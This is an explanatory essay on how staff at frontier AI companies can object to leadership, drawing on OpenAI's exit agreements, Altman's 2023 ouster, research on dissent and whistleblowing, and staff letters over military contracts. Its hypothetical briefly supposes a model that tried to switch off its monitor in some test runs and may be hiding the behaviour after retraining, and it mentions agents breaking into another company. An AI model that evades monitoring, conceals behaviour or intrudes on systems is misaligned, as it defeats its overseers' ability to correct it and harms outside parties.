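Executives may also have personal wealth at stake. Brockman testified that he owned about $30 billion of OpenAI shares, so a delay that cut the company's value by 1% would cost him about $300 million on paper. Sutskever put his stake at roughly $7 billion (Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion*, 2026). A purely financial explanation fits Altman less well. He testified that he had been the only person on the executive team without OpenAI equity (Lopatto, 2026), though Musk's lawyers suggested that he may have misled the Senate about his stake (Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court*). He also called his work at OpenAI the most meaningful thing in his life apart from his family, and someone who feels that way may find it as hard to step back as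 someone with $30 billion in shares.

Outsiders can't observe leaders' motives, but they can observe what leaders do when their interests conflict with the mission. Amodei's pause in late 2026 put revenue at risk for security work. That is some evidence that Anthropic doesn't base every decision on money, although a pause may also reassure regulators. OpenAI gave an investor a veto over the help its charter had promised to a rival. That is evidence in the other direction, because OpenAI raised money for its mission on terms that made part of the mission harder to carry out.

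### What employees have at stake

Frontier AI companies pay researchers partly in equity, which usually vests over several years. Suppose Ruth's employer granted her $4 million of shares that vest in 48 equal monthly parts of about $83,333 each, with the first six parts vesting together after six months. If she leaves in month four, she forfeits all the shares. If she leaves after month seven, she keeps seven parts, or about $583,000, and gives up the other $3.4 million.

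Leaving costs an employee more as the company's shares rise in value. If the shares triple after Ruth joins, each further month she stays is worth $250,000 to her, and leaving after month seven means giving up more than $10 million in unvested shares. Those shares are a reason to stay and to avoid being fired. Jacob Coxon also had unvested shares when he resigned from Anthropic. Ruth keeps her vested shares if she leaves, but if the company is private she may be unable to sell them for years, so she still has a reason not to damage it.

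Some people act against their financial interest. Twelve former OpenAI employees joined a court filing in Musk's lawsuit in 2025. One of them, Markov, told Fortune (2025) that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

For foreign staff, a dispute with a manager can put their right to stay in the country at risk. A researcher on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another employer to sponsor them, change to a different visa or leave. A researcher with this visa and children at a local school takes a much bigger risk by objecting than a colleague with a US passport.

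Many researchers also care a great deal about the work itself. OpenAI's early programmers took significant pay cuts to join what Altman told them would remain a nonprofit, and Sutskever turned down $6 million a year from Google. In 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how to keep far more capable AI under human control, and promised it 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, told Farrow and Marantz that it was "a pretty effective retention tool". But four people who worked on the team or closely with it said it received 1% to 2% of the company's computing power. Researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes.

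OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Campbell left later that year. She had learned that her own team, AGI Readiness, would close too, and she saw nowhere else in the company to do the work she wanted. Because the leaders who fund such work can end it, a researcher who believes it could prevent a disaster may put up with a great deal to keep it going.

People who object can also lose friends. Brockman said that he and Sutskever had been "joined at the hip" until Sutskever helped to remove Altman in 2023, and a lawyer for OpenAI said in 2026 that they had been estranged ever since. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, later left to start her own company. Farrow and Marantz report that Josh Kushner, an ally of Altman's, then called her to say that he was "concerned about" her reputation and that former colleagues saw her as an enemy. Kushner said through a representative that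 this account lacked context. Murati and Sutskever were both able to start companies, which few junior researchers could do.

Speaking out sometimes helps a career. AIWI studied six named whistleblowers from AI and big technology companies, and three of them later founded organisations concerned with AI accountability. AIWI picked well-known cases, so they are weak evidence about the average objector, but an executive may fairly point out that critics can have ambitions too.

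### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI once threatened to take back shares that departing employees had already earned. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company's exit agreement forbade them from ever criticising it or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity (Piper, quoted in Willison, 2024). For example, an employee who resigned with $2 million vested could have lost all of it for criticising the company or for refusing to promise not to.

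Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign. According to AIWI, he risked about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. Most others seem to have accepted the terms. According to a forum post cited by AIWI, the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees, and only five were publicly known to have been released.

The day after Piper's report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). He added that the provision should never have been in any OpenAI document, that he had not known about it and should have, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed" (statement reproduced in Pixel Envy, *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*).

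Piper then obtained some of the documents. OpenAI had sometimes given people only a week to choose between their equity and their freedom to criticise the company, according to Gizmodo. Altman, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and former head of personnel Diane Yoon had reportedly signed some of the papers that contained the clawback provisions. Chief operating officer Brad Lightcap had reportedly signed the non-disclosure agreement. A signature doesn't prove that an executive of a fast-growing company read every clause, so Altman may have been telling the truth. But he was responsible for knowing, as he admitted. AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024) describes such a severe provision as fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley, so it is harder to excuse as standard paperwork.

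On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It released most of them from their non-disparagement agreements (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024). It also promised to remove such clauses from its standard departure papers and not to enforce terms against soliciting its staff or customers, according to a CNBC report quoted in *OpenAI Fallout*. Kokotajlo therefore kept his shares even though he had refused to sign.

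OpenAI never carried out the threat, but that matters less than it may seem. People deciding whether to sign could not count on its restraint, and a company has no need to enforce a clause that everyone obeys. A court might have refused to uphold the terms, but few people would risk most of their savings on that. Executives have a fair interest in protecting trade secrets and stopping false attacks. But a confidentiality agreement protects secrets and defamation law covers damaging lies, so a lifelong ban on criticism mainly adds protection from honest criticism.

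Confidentiality duties remained after the change. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in a public letter that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*). They asked companies not to punish people who disclose risks publicly after other routes have failed. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted that they made few specific allegations. They may have had little to report, or their confidentiality agreements may still have stopped them from saying more.

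### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, and the staff's response helped bring him back within five days. The dismissal began with complaints from senior colleagues. Sutskever, who was also a director, testified in October 2025 that he had considered it for at least a year but waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). When the independent directors asked him for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it in a disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

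Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. In 2022 she had written Altman a list of complaints about constant panic, shifting priorities and decisions made behind her back. She later testified that her concerns were "completely management related" (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). She also said Altman told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*).

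Two of the independent directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, gave similar reasons. Toner cited a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. McCauley said the board doubted whether it could trust what he told it. She also accused him of misleading others about whether the model GPT-4 Turbo needed an internal safety review. But Toner said the safety of ChatGPT was not the board's main worry, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. The directors did not need to believe a model was dangerous to act, because they could not protect the mission if the chief executive misinformed them.

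The board announced Altman's dismissal, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It made Murati interim chief executive and replaced her two days later. Nadella offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman at Microsoft. More than 750 employees, the vast majority of the staff, then signed a letter threatening to accept Nadella's offer unless the board reversed its decision. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

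Meanwhile the directors had briefly discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. He thought that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission in extreme circumstances, but definitely was not then. Toner's answer makes sense if the mission is to benefit humanity, since a charity can serve its purpose by closing a harmful project. It was also alarming for anyone whose work, friends and savings were all at OpenAI.

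The company was worth around $90 billion, and employees were about to get a chance to sell some of their shares to investors. A collapse would probably have ended the sale, but the sale went ahead after Altman returned. According to a headline in Gwern's bibliography, staff received an extra month to opt in.

Later testimony both supported and weakened the case against Altman. Sutskever admitted that he had relied on Murati's account of the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, had not spoken to Kwon about it, and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said this had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge, and he called the board's process rushed. Altman testified that there had been misunderstandings and that he was "not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The current chairman, Bret Taylor, said Altman had been forthright with him.

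The law firm WilmerHale investigated and found "a breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). The firm never published a full report. The jury in Musk's case decided that he had sued too late and did not rule on his main complaint (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The witnesses had interests of their own. Murati and Sutskever had both founded competing companies, though Sutskever also had a $7 billion financial interest in OpenAI's success.

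### Why did the staff want Altman back?

Platformer argued that most employees preferred to work at a conventional startup, whose commercial prospects could make their equity worth millions of dollars. The pending share sale supports this mainly financial explanation. But money explains the threat to leave better than it explains any real wish to leave, because employees who moved to Microsoft would have held shares in a company with almost no staff. The threat made financial sense if they expected the board to give in.

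Some people signed or supported the letter for other reasons. Campbell testified that she backed Altman's return only because she thought it was the best way to stop OpenAI from falling apart. Sutskever said he signed to save the company and had not been worried about losing his equity. He had an obvious reason to deny a financial motive, but he had also just risked that equity by helping to dismiss Altman.

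Many employees probably did trust Altman, who had led the company through an extraordinary success. But their signatures are poor evidence of that trust, since Murati signed first and had supplied most of the evidence against him. Toner complained that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had influenced its decision. Employees therefore saw their interim chief executive siding with Altman and did not know that she had helped build the case for removing him.

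The directors made this worse by explaining almost nothing. Nadella, who headed OpenAI's largest investor, testified that he never got a clear account of what Altman had been less than candid about, so an ordinary engineer had little hope of getting one. In their letter, staff attacked the way the board had dismissed Altman and said that it had undermined the mission. Altman, meanwhile, was on the telephone for more than twelve hours a day. McCauley testified that directors had heard reports of him and Brockman calling employees to say that there had been "an evil coup". That evidence is second-hand, but it fits the general picture of Altman campaigning while the board kept quiet.

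Peer pressure is harder to prove, but the conditions for it existed. Hundreds of employees posted hearts and the same slogan online, so anyone who did not join in was easy to spot. Employees also had a reason to follow the crowd that had nothing to do with fear. A researcher might happily work for a new chief executive at an intact OpenAI, but prefer Microsoft to an office that half of her colleagues have left. Once she expects half of them to go, it makes sense for her to sign, whatever she thinks of Altman, and her signature gives the next person more reason to expect the same departures. The 750 signatures therefore can't count as 750 independent judgements that Altman should lead the company.

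Of these explanations, the board's poor communication probably mattered most, because it left employees to choose between a leader they knew and a decision nobody would explain. Money and the fear of collapse then discouraged them from waiting for an explanation. Trust in Altman must have played a part too, but nobody can tell how much of it would have survived if the staff had read Sutskever's memo.

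The episode should worry anyone who hopes that employees will guard a company's mission. OpenAI's staff had enough power to overturn the nonprofit board's decision, and they used it to restore a chief executive the board no longer trusted. Researchers have also used their bargaining power against their leaders. OpenAI's staff may have been right to back Altman, if the alternative was to hand the whole research team to Microsoft, which has no duty to humanity in its charter. But most of them could not judge whether he had misled the board, and nearly all of them stood to lose money if the company broke up. The board and Murati could have given them better information without publishing any screenshots. The directors could have described the kind of conduct that worried them, and Murati could have told her team what she had told the board.

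## How do managers and colleagues see a person who objects?

When Ruth argues against the release, she may believe she is helping the company. Her manager may see her objection as a threat, and her colleagues may wonder whether she still belongs there. Groups often treat members who reject their norms as traitors or as people who have stopped caring, according to *Redefining Loyalty* (2026), although some of these members object because they care a great deal.

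Research on how managers and colleagues react to a person who objects comes mostly from restaurants, universities, government agencies and online panels. None of the studies described here tested or surveyed staff at a frontier AI company, so their findings are predictions when applied to one. The interviews that Mills and Curi published in 2026 show that AI staff argue with their leaders, but not how the leaders rate them for it. AI researchers may face milder reactions than restaurant staff because they are harder to replace, or harsher ones because so much money depends on a release.

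### How managers rate people who challenge them

*The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) compared managers' reactions to two ways of speaking up. Challenging voice aims to change an accepted policy or practice, and supportive voice defends it. According to the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication*, the first of Burris's three studies surveyed managers and their supervisors in 281 restaurants. It linked supportive voice to better performance ratings and challenging voice to worse ones.

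In the second study, 45 business students and working professionals played the part of a manager and read about an employee who spoke in one way or the other. From this written material alone, they rated the challenging employee as less loyal, more threatening and worse at the job, and they were less willing to adopt the employee's ideas.

In the third study, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned how to supply a new music department in a small chain of bookshops. According to Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* (2013), everyone received facts that favoured one plan, but one member of each team also received facts showing that a different plan would work better and was told to speak up. The more often a member challenged the favoured plan, the lower the leader tended to rate that person and the value of their comments. Burris presented half of the informed members as experts. Leaders valued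 the experts' comments more, but they marked down experts who made many challenges as much as anyone else. The two summaries give the direction of these effects but not their size.

Troy Smith and colleagues found a similar pattern in two studies, described in NC State's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line* (2025). In China, 143 managers taking business degrees and 266 of their employees, forming 315 manager-employee pairs, completed three surveys over six weeks. In the United States, 528 adults imagined leading a company and read about an employee whose behaviour the researchers varied at random. In both studies, leaders were less willing to empower employees who challenged them, because they saw the challenge as a threat to their leadership. They took supportive remarks as a sign that the employee shared their goals. But leaders did not feel threatened by challenges from employees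 who also gave them a lot of practical help, such as with a heavy workload.

That exception gives Ruth a way to protect herself, although her late nights on the chief executive's projects have no bearing on how dangerous a model is. The exception is also partly reasonable, because a leader who cannot see Ruth's motives can see whether she helps when things are difficult, and someone who wanted the company to fail probably would not.

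Being close to the leader seems to matter less. The University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships, study shows* reports on research into "prohibitive voice", or warning of a risk or objecting to how things are done. Contrary to what the researchers expected, employees who had strong relationships with their leaders did not give such warnings more readily, and those leaders were not more receptive to them. Ruth should not assume that a friendly chief executive will welcome her logs.

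Some of the hostility may come from insecurity. Fast, Burris and Bartel argued in 2014 that managers who doubt their own competence are less willing to hear objections. If so, a leader who snaps at a researcher may be less sure of the decision than the researcher thinks. Executives at frontier companies have good reason to doubt themselves, since they make decisions about systems nobody fully understands.

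Speaking up doesn't always harm a career. Burris, Detert and Romney (2013) note in *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* that earlier research had found both good and bad outcomes for employees who tried to improve things.

### What if the objector is wrong?

An executive may answer that some objectors deserve the poor ratings their managers give them. Some people have bad judgement, resent the boss or keep repeating a point that everyone has already considered. Surveys like the one in the restaurants cannot rule this out, because weak performers may also complain the most.

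In experiments with invented employees, researchers randomly assign people to read about an employee who challenges others or one who supports them. The challenge itself lowers the ratings, since a real employee's bad temper or poor record cannot explain the difference. This doesn't prove that the raters are biased, because someone who knows nothing else about an employee might reasonably take frequent objections as a sign of trouble.

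Burris's bookshop experiment comes closer to settling the question, because the objectors had the right answer. But Burris did not control how many challenges each person made, and those who made the most may have argued clumsily or irritated the team. The leader also lacked the extra facts, so could not easily tell a well-informed objector from a stubborn one. Ruth's chief executive has the same difficulty with any researcher who understands a test better than he does.

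Nextgov also describes an experiment with US Navy bombing crews in the 1950s. When the pilot knew the correct answer, 94% of the group accepted it, compared with 80% when the navigator knew it and 63% when the gunner did. The answer was correct every time, so its quality cannot explain the gap. Crews may have had good reason to trust pilots in general, but relying on rank led them to reject the gunner's correct answer more than a third of the time.

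These experiments show that being right does not protect an objector. They cannot show how often real objectors are right, which may take years to find out at an AI company. Suppose a chief executive hears 20 objections to releases and 4 are correct. If he rejects them all, he is right 80% of the time and may conclude that he has good judgement, even if one of the 4 correct objections concerned a catastrophe. He would do better to judge each objection by its evidence than by how often the objector has agreed with him.

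### Why people keep quiet

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries, all recruited from part-time business courses. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss, and only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up.

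The most common fear among the 40 interviewees, who could give more than one reason, was that others would label them or view them negatively, for example as a "troublemaker" or a "complainer". 30% mentioned this. Another 27.5% worried about damaging relationships, 25% thought that speaking up would make no difference, 22.5% feared punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion, and 20% did not want to hurt somebody else. The gap between 30% and 22.5% is only three people, so the order of the fears could easily be different in another sample. Whatever the order, a company's promise never to dismiss anyone for objecting would not address several of these fears.

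Milliken and colleagues suggest how being labeled a troublemaker can do lasting harm, though they call this part of their theory speculative. Once people see Joe that way, they take even a simple question from him as a sign of trouble. They trust him less and leave him out of discussions, so he finds it harder to get the information and help he needs to do his work. His work then gets worse, which seems to confirm that he was a problem all along.

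If people at an AI company stop cooperating with a researcher after she objects, her work could suffer, because she needs computing time and other teams' help to run her experiments. Poor performance would then be harder to interpret. If her manager says a year later that she has achieved little and that nobody wants to work with her, both statements may be true, and both may be results of how people treated her after she objected.

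Silence can also mislead leaders about how many people are worried. Of the 34 interviewees who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. An executive who presents a release plan and hears no objections may assume that everyone agrees when half the people present have doubts.

Later research points to powerlessness as well as fear. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one of employees in many industries. Feeling powerless played a key part in silence, though less so when a supervisor was open to hearing from staff. Researchers at AI companies can find other jobs more easily than most people, but a junior engineer may feel just as powerless as a nurse when a chief executive she has never met makes the decision.

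Colleagues have their own reasons to dislike an objector. In a review, Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) note that people who took part in morally questionable conduct often denigrate the person who speaks out against it. The engineers who trained Ruth's model may take her warning as a judgement on them, even if she criticises only the release date.

### Why committed members may object

The social psychologist Dominic Packer's normative conflict model helps explain why someone would take these risks. *Research Program*, from Packer's Group Processes Lab, says the model addresses when and why group members decide to dissent. Packer distinguishes between two behaviors that both look like a failure to conform. Dissenters challenge a norm because they want to change it and improve the group, while disengaged members drift away from the group.

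The model starts with a member who sees a conflict between what the group does and another standard that matters. A member who identifies strongly with the group is likely to challenge a norm they think harms it. In experiments, strongly identified members were willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could harm their group, but not after thinking about how it could harm individuals. They also tended to cite the group's interests when explaining their past disagreements.

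In a student journal paper, *Applying the Normative Conflict Model to Organizational Deviance*, Gutworth (2013) extended the idea to employees. The paper found that this kind of conflict can lead people to break an organisation's norms constructively or destructively, depending on their emotional commitment to the organisation.

If Packer is right, the researcher who quotes the charter at every meeting may be more attached to the company than the one who has stopped attending. An executive who gets rid of the first and keeps the second could end up with a calmer company whose staff care less about its mission. But although Packer's model predicts that committed members will object in certain conditions, it does not follow that most objectors are committed.

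### Fairness, loyalty and reporting wrongdoing

Other psychologists have found that loyalty can keep people quiet. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, ran five online studies on whether people would report somebody else's wrongdoing. In the first, 83 people said how much they valued fairness relative to loyalty, then rated how likely they would be to report seven offences, from taking $1 out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing, committed by people ranging from strangers to close relatives. The more they valued fairness over loyalty, the more likely they said they were to report, but the correlation was modest, at 0.28, and accounts for about 8% of the variation between people.

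The next two studies tested cause and effect. The researchers asked 142 people in one study and 151 in the other to write about either why fairness matters more than loyalty or why loyalty matters more than fairness. On a seven-point scale of willingness to report, the fairness writers averaged 4.98 and the loyalty writers 4.47 in the first study, compared with 4.67 and 4.30 in the second. These gaps were 0.47 and 0.36 standard deviations. The essays mainly affected people's willingness to report friends and relatives, and made no clear difference for strangers.

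In another study, 135 people recalled a time when they had or had not reported someone they knew. Those who had reported rated fairness 8.0 out of 10 as a reason and loyalty 4.7, while those who had not rated fairness 4.5 and loyalty 7.6. They may have come up with these reasons only afterwards, so the last study observed behaviour. In it, 157 people wrote about fairness or loyalty among online workers, then saw another worker's careless typing and could recommend barring that worker from future studies. The fairness group was harsher by 0.37 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the fairness group would be harsher than one from the loyalty group about 60% of the time. Reporting a stranger's careless typing is very different from reporting one's chief executive.

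Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, analyzed a 2010 survey that 42,020 US federal employees answered. In the previous year, 3,770 of them had seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency. Of these, 1,764 reported it to someone who could act, and 1,312 did not report it at all.

The researchers compared these two groups on 14 factors at once. Each extra point on a scale of concern for others was associated with 32% higher odds of reporting, and each extra point on a loyalty scale was associated with 12% lower odds. For someone with an even chance of reporting, an extra point of concern for others would raise the chance to 57%, and an extra point of loyalty would lower it to 47%. The link with loyalty became weaker, and statistically marginal, once the researchers controlled for how often the wrongdoing happened and how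 much it cost. Fear of reprisal predicted what employees said they would do in a hypothetical case, but not whether they had actually reported wrongdoing.

This seems to contradict Packer, but the survey's "loyalty" scale measured how much people worried about getting someone into trouble, harming the agency's reputation, upsetting co-workers or looking disloyal, not their loyalty to a mission. The statement "I am prepared to make enormous sacrifices for the good of the agency" is much closer to loyalty to a mission, but it counted towards the scale for concern for others, which was associated with more reporting. Dungan and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity. They also cite an experiment in which reminding people of loyalty to their group made them more willing to report wrongdoing, the opposite of what the essay studies would suggest.

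van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) offer a way to reconcile these results. They argue that people who value loyalty are more likely to report when they think about the situation abstractly. Reminders of the larger groups to which employees belong may then make reporting easier. Waytz and colleagues similarly suggested presenting whistleblowing as a "larger loyalty" to society. By appealing to humanity in their missions, OpenAI and Anthropic may have made their employees readier to speak up than the employees of an ordinary firm. Nobody seems to have tested this.

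The federal survey is also useful to executives who want to keep disputes inside the company. Only 359 of the 1,764 people who reported wrongdoing went to an outside body such as a law enforcement agency, a union or the press, and 272 of those 359 had also reported it internally. Employees who thought their organisation was fair, or who said it had taught them about their rights and how to report, were more likely to keep their reports internal. Neither moral scale predicted which route people took. These data do not support the assumption that people who go outside care less about the organisation or have worse motives.

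### Criticism from insiders and outsiders

Ruth has one advantage over a journalist or an outside activist, because people usually take criticism of their group better from a fellow member than from an outsider who makes the same criticism. The psychologist Matthew Hornsey calls this the intergroup sensitivity effect. In an early experiment, Australians read negative comments about Australia attributed to either an Australian or a foreigner. They tolerated the Australian's criticism well and were more defensive about the foreigner's.

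Listeners seem to care more about a critic's motives than about how much the critic knows. *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside* (Hornsey and Imani, 2004) examined in three experiments whether outsiders meet more defensiveness because they know less about the group. In the University of Queensland's *It's ok if we say it, no one else can* (2004), Hornsey explains that foreigners who had lived and worked in Australia for several years met just as much defensiveness as those who had never visited. Listeners tend to assume that an insider wants the group to do better and that an outsider is hostile. Rösler et al. (2021) also link the defensive response to negative assumptions about the critic.

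Many of the early studies were too small to be reliable. *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect* reports a larger, preregistered experiment that replicated the effect. It was even stronger among bystanders who belonged to neither group. Hurt pride cannot explain the bystanders' reaction, so people may follow a general norm against criticising groups they don't belong to.

This predicts that people at AI companies will be less receptive to criticism from an outside evaluator than from an employee with the same test results. A safety researcher who resigns may also lose the benefit of the doubt, despite knowing just as much as before. However, the experiments did not test former members, and colleagues might still regard them as insiders, especially if they left on good terms.

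### When an objection looks like help or betrayal

The insider's advantage depends on the audience. In experiments, it held when the critic spoke privately but disappeared when the criticism was clearly addressed to a large public. Insiders also got a worse reception when they criticised their group to outsiders than to fellow members. Inside companies, a public objection makes it harder for a manager to look competent, and managers respond more defensively to concerns that employees raise in front of other people than to those raised one-on-one, particularly if the manager and employee are not close.

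Ruth would therefore probably get the best reception if she took her logs to the chief executive privately, and the worst if he first read about them in a newspaper. Raising them at a meeting with her colleagues would fall somewhere in between. But she wants more than a good reception. A leader can politely ignore a private warning, and colleagues who share her worry will never learn that she had it too. She might start with a private conversation and follow it with a written summary. If she tells the chief executive before she shows the summary to anyone else who is cleared to see it, he will have no reason to feel ambushed.

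Ruth's wording could also make a difference. If she tells the chief executive "You are betraying the mission", she accuses him of bad faith and gives him a reason to think about his reputation instead of the model. She could instead say that she wants the release to succeed, that the model tried to switch off its monitor in 4 of 200 runs, and that the retrained version may only be hiding the behaviour. If the company's safety policy requires an answer to that problem before release, she can present a delay as following the policy. Burris defines supportive voice as defending existing policies, so Ruth's objection would fit the definition even though it opposes what the chief executive wants. Burris did not test such a case, and a chief executive in a hurry may still see the objection only as a challenge.

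If Ruth softens her message so much that it sounds like a minor suggestion, the chief executive may not realise that she thinks there is a 3% chance of disaster. She should leave out any accusation but still state her 3% estimate.

Timing may be the hardest thing for an objector to control. *Effect of Threat and Social Identity on Reactions to Ingroup Criticism* describes three experiments in which insiders who criticized their group lost their advantage over outsiders when listeners felt that the group was under threat, and listeners became more suspicious of the insiders' motives. People at an AI company feel threatened when a rival releases a better model, a government cancels a contract, or the company's own agents break into another company. Staff have the most reason to object at these times, but leaders are also most likely to mistake an objection for an attack.

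Ruth would have done better to ask the chief executive months earlier, when the company was planning its tests, how many failed runs would justify a delay. She could then have reminded him of his answer. That works only for dangers someone has foreseen, and her logs arrived three weeks before the release. When a problem appears that late, much depends on the leader. In the last of the three experiments, reminders of the importance of dissent and free speech made people more open to criticism of their group. The chief executive could give such a reminder himself, before anyone in the room has seen the logs.

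## When has pressure from staff changed a company's decision?

If Ruth's chief executive hears her out and still refuses to delay the release, she can't overrule him. Her colleagues can't either, but he needs them to build the next model. His reaction will depend on how many of them agree with her, how hard they are to replace, and whether he believes they would leave.

### Where staff power comes from

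The best machine-learning researchers are in very short supply. Curi reports that competition for them in 2025 pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Some researchers also have favourable vesting schedules, so they would lose less money by walking out. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their top researchers. This investor saw a commercial reason to listen to the people who want caution, although investors usually have reasons to want speed.

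A large company can survive one resignation, so most researchers have much more power as a group. A threat to leave together is credible if they have somewhere to go, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023 when Microsoft offered to hire them all. It is less credible from people who want the whole industry to slow down, because their obvious alternative is a rival moving just as fast.

Researchers can also embarrass their employers by complaining publicly. Frontier companies mostly let their researchers say what they like on X, according to Curi, so legislators and potential recruits can read a complaint within minutes.

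Signing a letter with many colleagues is safer than protesting alone. Suppose Ruth's company is willing to lose up to five researchers to punish a protest. If she protests alone, she will certainly be dismissed. If she signs a letter with 499 others and the company picks five at random, her risk is 1%. If dismissal would cost her $3.4 million in unvested shares, signing the letter instead of protesting alone reduces her expected loss to $34,000. The company could easily dismiss one objector, but it can't dismiss 500 without crippling its research.

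Real companies don't choose whom to punish at random, because organisers and early signers stand out. A manager can also punish someone quietly by assigning them a dull project. Anonymity protects the people who use it but increases the risk to those who sign by name. If half of the 500 hide their names, the risk to each named signer doubles to 2%. Verification helps because leaders can trust the total without knowing every name, provided they trust whoever checked that the signers work at the company.

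A staff letter is less persuasive because it is safe to sign. Five hundred signatures show that 500 people agree with the text, but not that any of them would resign over it.

It is hard to prove that a letter from staff changed a decision, because leaders rarely admit to giving way, and customers, politicians and rivals may be pushing them in the same direction. The best evidence comes from cases where leaders first refused, then gave way against their commercial interest, with no other good explanation for the change.

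### Project Maven

Google's Project Maven contract comes close to meeting that standard. In 2018 the company was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone surveillance footage, partly to select targets. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that thousands of employees signed a petition against the work and several resigned. Google's leaders resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract. They also published AI principles in which they promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

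Google's leaders first defended the lucrative work and then gave it up, so the staff very probably changed the decision. But the staff did not stop the drone programme. Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. In February 2025 Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance from its website.

Google's leaders also seem to have learned how to prevent another staff protest like the one over Project Maven. A former employee who resigned over the project told Nolan that the company later closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise.

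### The Pentagon contracts of 2026

The next big test came when Anthropic's leaders refused to allow the Pentagon "all lawful use" of its models without limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI, and in February 2026 staff at both companies began signing an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", that urged their leaders to refuse too. They argued that officials were trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, a strategy that could work only "if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026).

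The open letter's organisers, who said they had no ties to any AI company or political group, verified the signatures and let signers remain anonymous. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reported an early count of 175 signers from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. When the total passed 450, about half had given their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The total had reached nearly 900 by 10 March. The Decoder also describes a separate letter in which more than 100 Google AI employees asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same limits. Workers at Amazon and Microsoft joined similar campaigns (HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*).

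The leaders did not stand together. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. Altman could learn from the letter what hundreds of employees wanted, but not whether Google's executives would refuse to sign, and each company could win business by signing if the others refused.

OpenAI partly retreated after its staff protested, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for what he called a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said that OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Staff pressure probably contributed, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the boycott. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use its models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. However, OpenAI has published only part of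 the contract, and other clauses may undermine that guarantee.

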